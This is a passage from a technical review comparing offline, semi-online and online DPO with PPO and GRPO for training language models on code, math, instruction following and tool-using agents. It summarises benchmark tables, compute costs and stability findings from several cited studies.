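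Iterative DPO's poor result is harder to blame on the data, because it trained on new programs with nearly perfect labels and still did worse than supervised training. This suggests that the loss is at fault. But when none of a model's five programs for an APPS problem passed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so some of the preferred programs still didn't come from the model. PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64 and no advantage normalisation, it solved only 18.0% of introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. It overtook iterative DPO after the team normalised advantages, enlarged the batch and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. Similar effort on iterative DPO might have narrowed the gap.

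*Unpacking DPO and PPO* compares the two methods using preference data rather than tests. The researchers trained 13-billion-parameter models on five preference datasets, and PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs that DPO used directly. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. The coding score was 45.1 before training, 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO, so more than half of PPO's coding lead came from DPO making the model worse. PPO can also use prompts that have no stored responses. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62% with a large reward model and the benchmark's training problems as prompts.

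### The same checks on other models' answers

Pyatkin and colleagues ran a closer comparison for instructions such as word counts, in which DPO and GRPO used the same prompts, constraints and verification functions. The table gives scores in percent.

| Starting model and test | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Tülu 3, IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Fine-tuned Tülu 3, IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
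| DPO-trained Tülu 3, IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| DPO-trained Tülu 3, IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, where the extra round of DPO slightly lowered the score of the model already trained with DPO. The leads are much smaller on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints. The 1.3-point gap there amounts to four prompts out of 300.

The team built the DPO pairs from responses by five other models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, rather than by Tülu 3 8B, the model in training. Each pair combined a response that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. Such pairs were hard to find because the best of the five models met every constraint in only 26% of its responses and the worst in 6%, and they tended to succeed on the same easy prompts. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and only 2% were to prompts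 with five. DPO and GRPO both trained on the 31,751 prompts that remained, so the easy prompts alone don't explain GRPO's lead.

At least three other differences between GRPO and DPO could explain the result. GRPO uses a different loss, it trains on the policy's own responses, and it can give a response that meets four of five constraints a higher reward than one that meets three. Each DPO pair only contrasted a response that met every constraint with one that failed at least one. A DPO run on pairs sampled from Tülu 3 8B itself would have helped to separate these causes.

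### Changing only the age of the responses

Lanchantin and colleagues kept the DPO loss fixed and varied which version of the model generated the responses. One copy of the model trains while another generates responses, and the generating copy receives the new weights after every $s$ updates. With $s = 1$, this is online DPO. If the generating copy never receives new weights, every response comes from the original model and the training is offline. They call training with values in between semi-online DPO.

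The separate training runs on mathematics and chat used the same starting model, verifier and reward model as the joint training. The MATH-500 and AlpacaEval figures are percentages, and GPT-4o judged the chat responses.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
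| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 steps | not run | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's own table of chat results appears to have two columns swapped. It prints these AlpacaEval figures under Arena-Hard, but their error format and the paper's later results show where they belong.)

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on MATH-500 and only about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval. Updating the model that generates the training responses every 100 steps was enough to close the gap in mathematics. GRPO, which uses a different loss, scored within the margin of error of online DPO in mathematics. On chat, the order of the two depends on the judge. GRPO has the higher Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as the judge, while online DPO leads by 60.1 to 55.0 with an older GPT-4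 judge.

The team also changed the loss while still training on fresh responses. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, added the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, and added a term that raises the probability of the preferred answer. None of these changes made a substantial difference. This result, together with the table, is the best evidence that stale responses cause most of the gap.

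The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the reference model was fixed in some runs and updated along with the policy in others. Updating the reference lets the policy drift further from its starting point, which may account for part of the gain. The standard errors measure variation across repeated samples from a trained model, so they don't show how much the results would change with a second training run.

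These results also conflict with the failure of iterative DPO on contest problems. One possible reason is that Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem for which the model had no correct answer, while Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset instead. Contest code is also harder, so a model produces correct solutions less often. Neither study tests these explanations.

### Turning a score into new pairs

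Online DPO can use any score that PPO can, because the trainer runs the scorers on each new batch and forms pairs from the totals.

Suppose four new date parsers have total rewards of 1.9, 0.4, 0.3 and -0.6. The trainer pairs the program that scored 1.9 with the one that scored -0.6. If the updated policy then starts producing a new kind of faulty parser, the next batch will contain examples that fail the tests and can become rejected responses, whereas a stored file would never include them.

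The same procedure works for agents that use tools. *ToolBrain* (2025) describes a framework that runs an agent several times on each task, scores every complete run with a reward function, and builds DPO pairs from the scored runs.

Many developers still treat such rewards as a reason to avoid DPO altogether. Ordinary DPO relies on pairs collected in advance and doesn't interact with the environment, so *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that rewards from benchmarks on real machines require an online method. But a trainer could give DPO the same measurements by timing each new batch of programs and pairing a fast one with a slow one.

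### A policy gradient on stored code

The reverse experiment keeps the stored responses and replaces the DPO loss with one from online training. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8,321 Python submissions to 609 programming problems. The dataset already recorded each submission's result, so the team didn't have to run any code. They gave a program +1 for passing every test, -0.1 for failing one, -0.5 for a crash or a timeout and -1 for not compiling. They computed GRPO-style advantages in groups of four submissions that always included a success and a failure.

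Training raised scores on MBPP, the set of short Python problems, by a relative 48% for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Ten passes through the data on a single GPU took 35 minutes for the smaller model and just under three hours for the larger. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the team appears to have compared learning rates and stopping points on MBPP itself.

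The small model peaked after four passes and solved nothing by the seventh. Every model family collapsed similarly at some settings, and the log-probabilities of the stored tokens became highly variable in those runs.

One possible reason is that a policy gradient on fresh samples weights each response by its current probability, so a bad response has less influence as that probability falls. In a stored dataset, the same response appears on every pass with the same negative advantage, so training keeps lowering its probability long after the policy has stopped generating it. The loss in this experiment had no clipping or KL penalty to limit this effect.

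Anand and colleagues argue that human-written code may be similar enough to a pretrained model's own output that training on stored submissions works as well as training on new samples from the model. Their early gains fit this idea. CodeLlama reached only 9% on MBPP, which could mean that the human code was less similar to its output. But they didn't train any model online on the same problems, so the experiment can't show how much improvement they missed by using stored data.

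### A test across model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared several algorithms on Qwen 2.5 models using a shared codebase. The DPO pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K training problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K was 31.2% before training, 49.1% after DPO and 58.0% after an online variant of GRPO. At 0.5 billion, DPO scored slightly higher than the GRPO variant, at 34.0% against 32.5%.

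The online lead at 1.5 billion parameters may reflect better adherence to an answer format more than better reasoning. On MATH, a harder benchmark, all five methods that Li tested at that size ended within 0.54 points of one another. Training on fresh samples was also not enough by itself to beat DPO, since two other online variants of GRPO scored lower on GSM8K, at 39.6% and 5.2%. However, those figures come from early checkpoints, and Li calls the lower one pathological.

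Changing the offline loss made little difference. Li trained 20 variants of DPO five times each, and none was significantly better than the original. Loss changes also had little effect in Lanchantin's online runs. Li had no online results for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so we can't tell from this study whether the gap between online and offline training persists as models grow. At 7 billion parameters, DPO raised accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%, which leaves less room for an online method to do better.

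### Agents that use tools

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that GRPO is rapidly becoming the standard way to train agents. Two recent results suggest that methods that use less compute can sometimes perform about as well.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) starts from recorded conversations in which an expert agent completes a task. At each step, the current model proposes four actions. The trainer removes any that match the expert's, takes the most probable of the rest as the rejected response and uses the expert's action as the preferred one. It never carries out the proposed actions. On τ-bench retail, a test of customer-service agents, a 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 21.7% of tasks after supervised training, 41.4% after this form of DPO and 40.0% after GRPO.

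The difference between the last two is too small to show that DPO is better, but matching GRPO without running the environment is useful. The method regularly samples new mistakes from the current model, so only the tool use is offline, although Chen and Yuille call the method offline. The reward is also different, because the method assumes that any action unlike the expert's is wrong. It would penalise an agent for checking an order before the customer's account if the expert checked the account first. It also needs expert conversations, which may not exist for a new tool.

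In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter web-research agent entirely on stored data. They fine-tuned it on 33,000 recorded searches, then used DPO on 21,000 pairs ranked by a language-model judge. DPO improved the agent on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The table compares it with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size that had online training.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, supervised | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer, online |
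|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent wins three benchmarks, but they had different training data and rewards, so this is weak evidence about the algorithms. Comparing an agent with its own supervised version is more informative, and these comparisons show that online training can clearly add a lot for research agents, though it doesn't always. On BrowseComp, it raised the score of WebSailor-v2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, from 24.4 to 35.3, but raised the score of DeepDive, which has 9 billion parameters, only from 5.6 to 6.3.

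*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a small result in favour of DPO. In this work, a language model writes plans for another agent, which had a success rate of 0.21 when the planner was trained with DPO and 0.18 with GRPO. The paper suggests that DPO suits the task because rewards vary in size from one instruction to another. This explanation is unconvincing because GRPO also compares plans only within the same instruction.

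The largest model in the direct comparisons here is Xu's, with 34 billion parameters, and the newer comparisons use much smaller models. It is still unknown whether offline training falls further behind online training or catches up in the largest models.

### When stored responses are good enough

Generating new responses during training can be expensive. When Zhou and colleagues tried GRPO on their research agent, 50 steps cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, or 17 to 25 hours in total. Sampling many rollouts at once also risked hitting the search service's rate limits. Their comparison table lists the offline method's search cost as zero, which leaves out the searches needed to build the dataset. The 33,000 recorded searches alone, at about 11 tool calls each, required some 370,000 calls. The saving comes from reuse, since other developers can train on the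 same files without paying for those calls again.

Online training can also be less stable. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs suddenly diverge and reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits its response to tiny gradients. On mathematics problems, online training also made the policy's choice of next token much less varied. If variety falls far enough, all the responses to a problem look alike and the trainer has nothing to compare.

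Offline DPO is still reasonable when each new score requires a person, a paid service or an action that would be risky to repeat. It is also a sensible first stage when the stored responses resemble what the model writes. There is little reason to use it for code with a fast test suite, because running the tests adds little compute beyond generating the responses.

Semi-online DPO is often a good compromise. The generating model can produce responses for many batches in parallel without waiting for each update, and an agent's slow tool calls don't have to hold up training. The best refresh interval depends on the task: refreshing every 100 steps worked well for mathematics but was too unstable for chat, where the dataset was smaller and 32 steps covered every prompt. A developer who starts offline can decide whether to refresh by periodically running the tests on a few hundred new responses.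 If the DPO loss keeps falling but the pass rate on those responses stops improving, the stored pairs have probably stopped helping.
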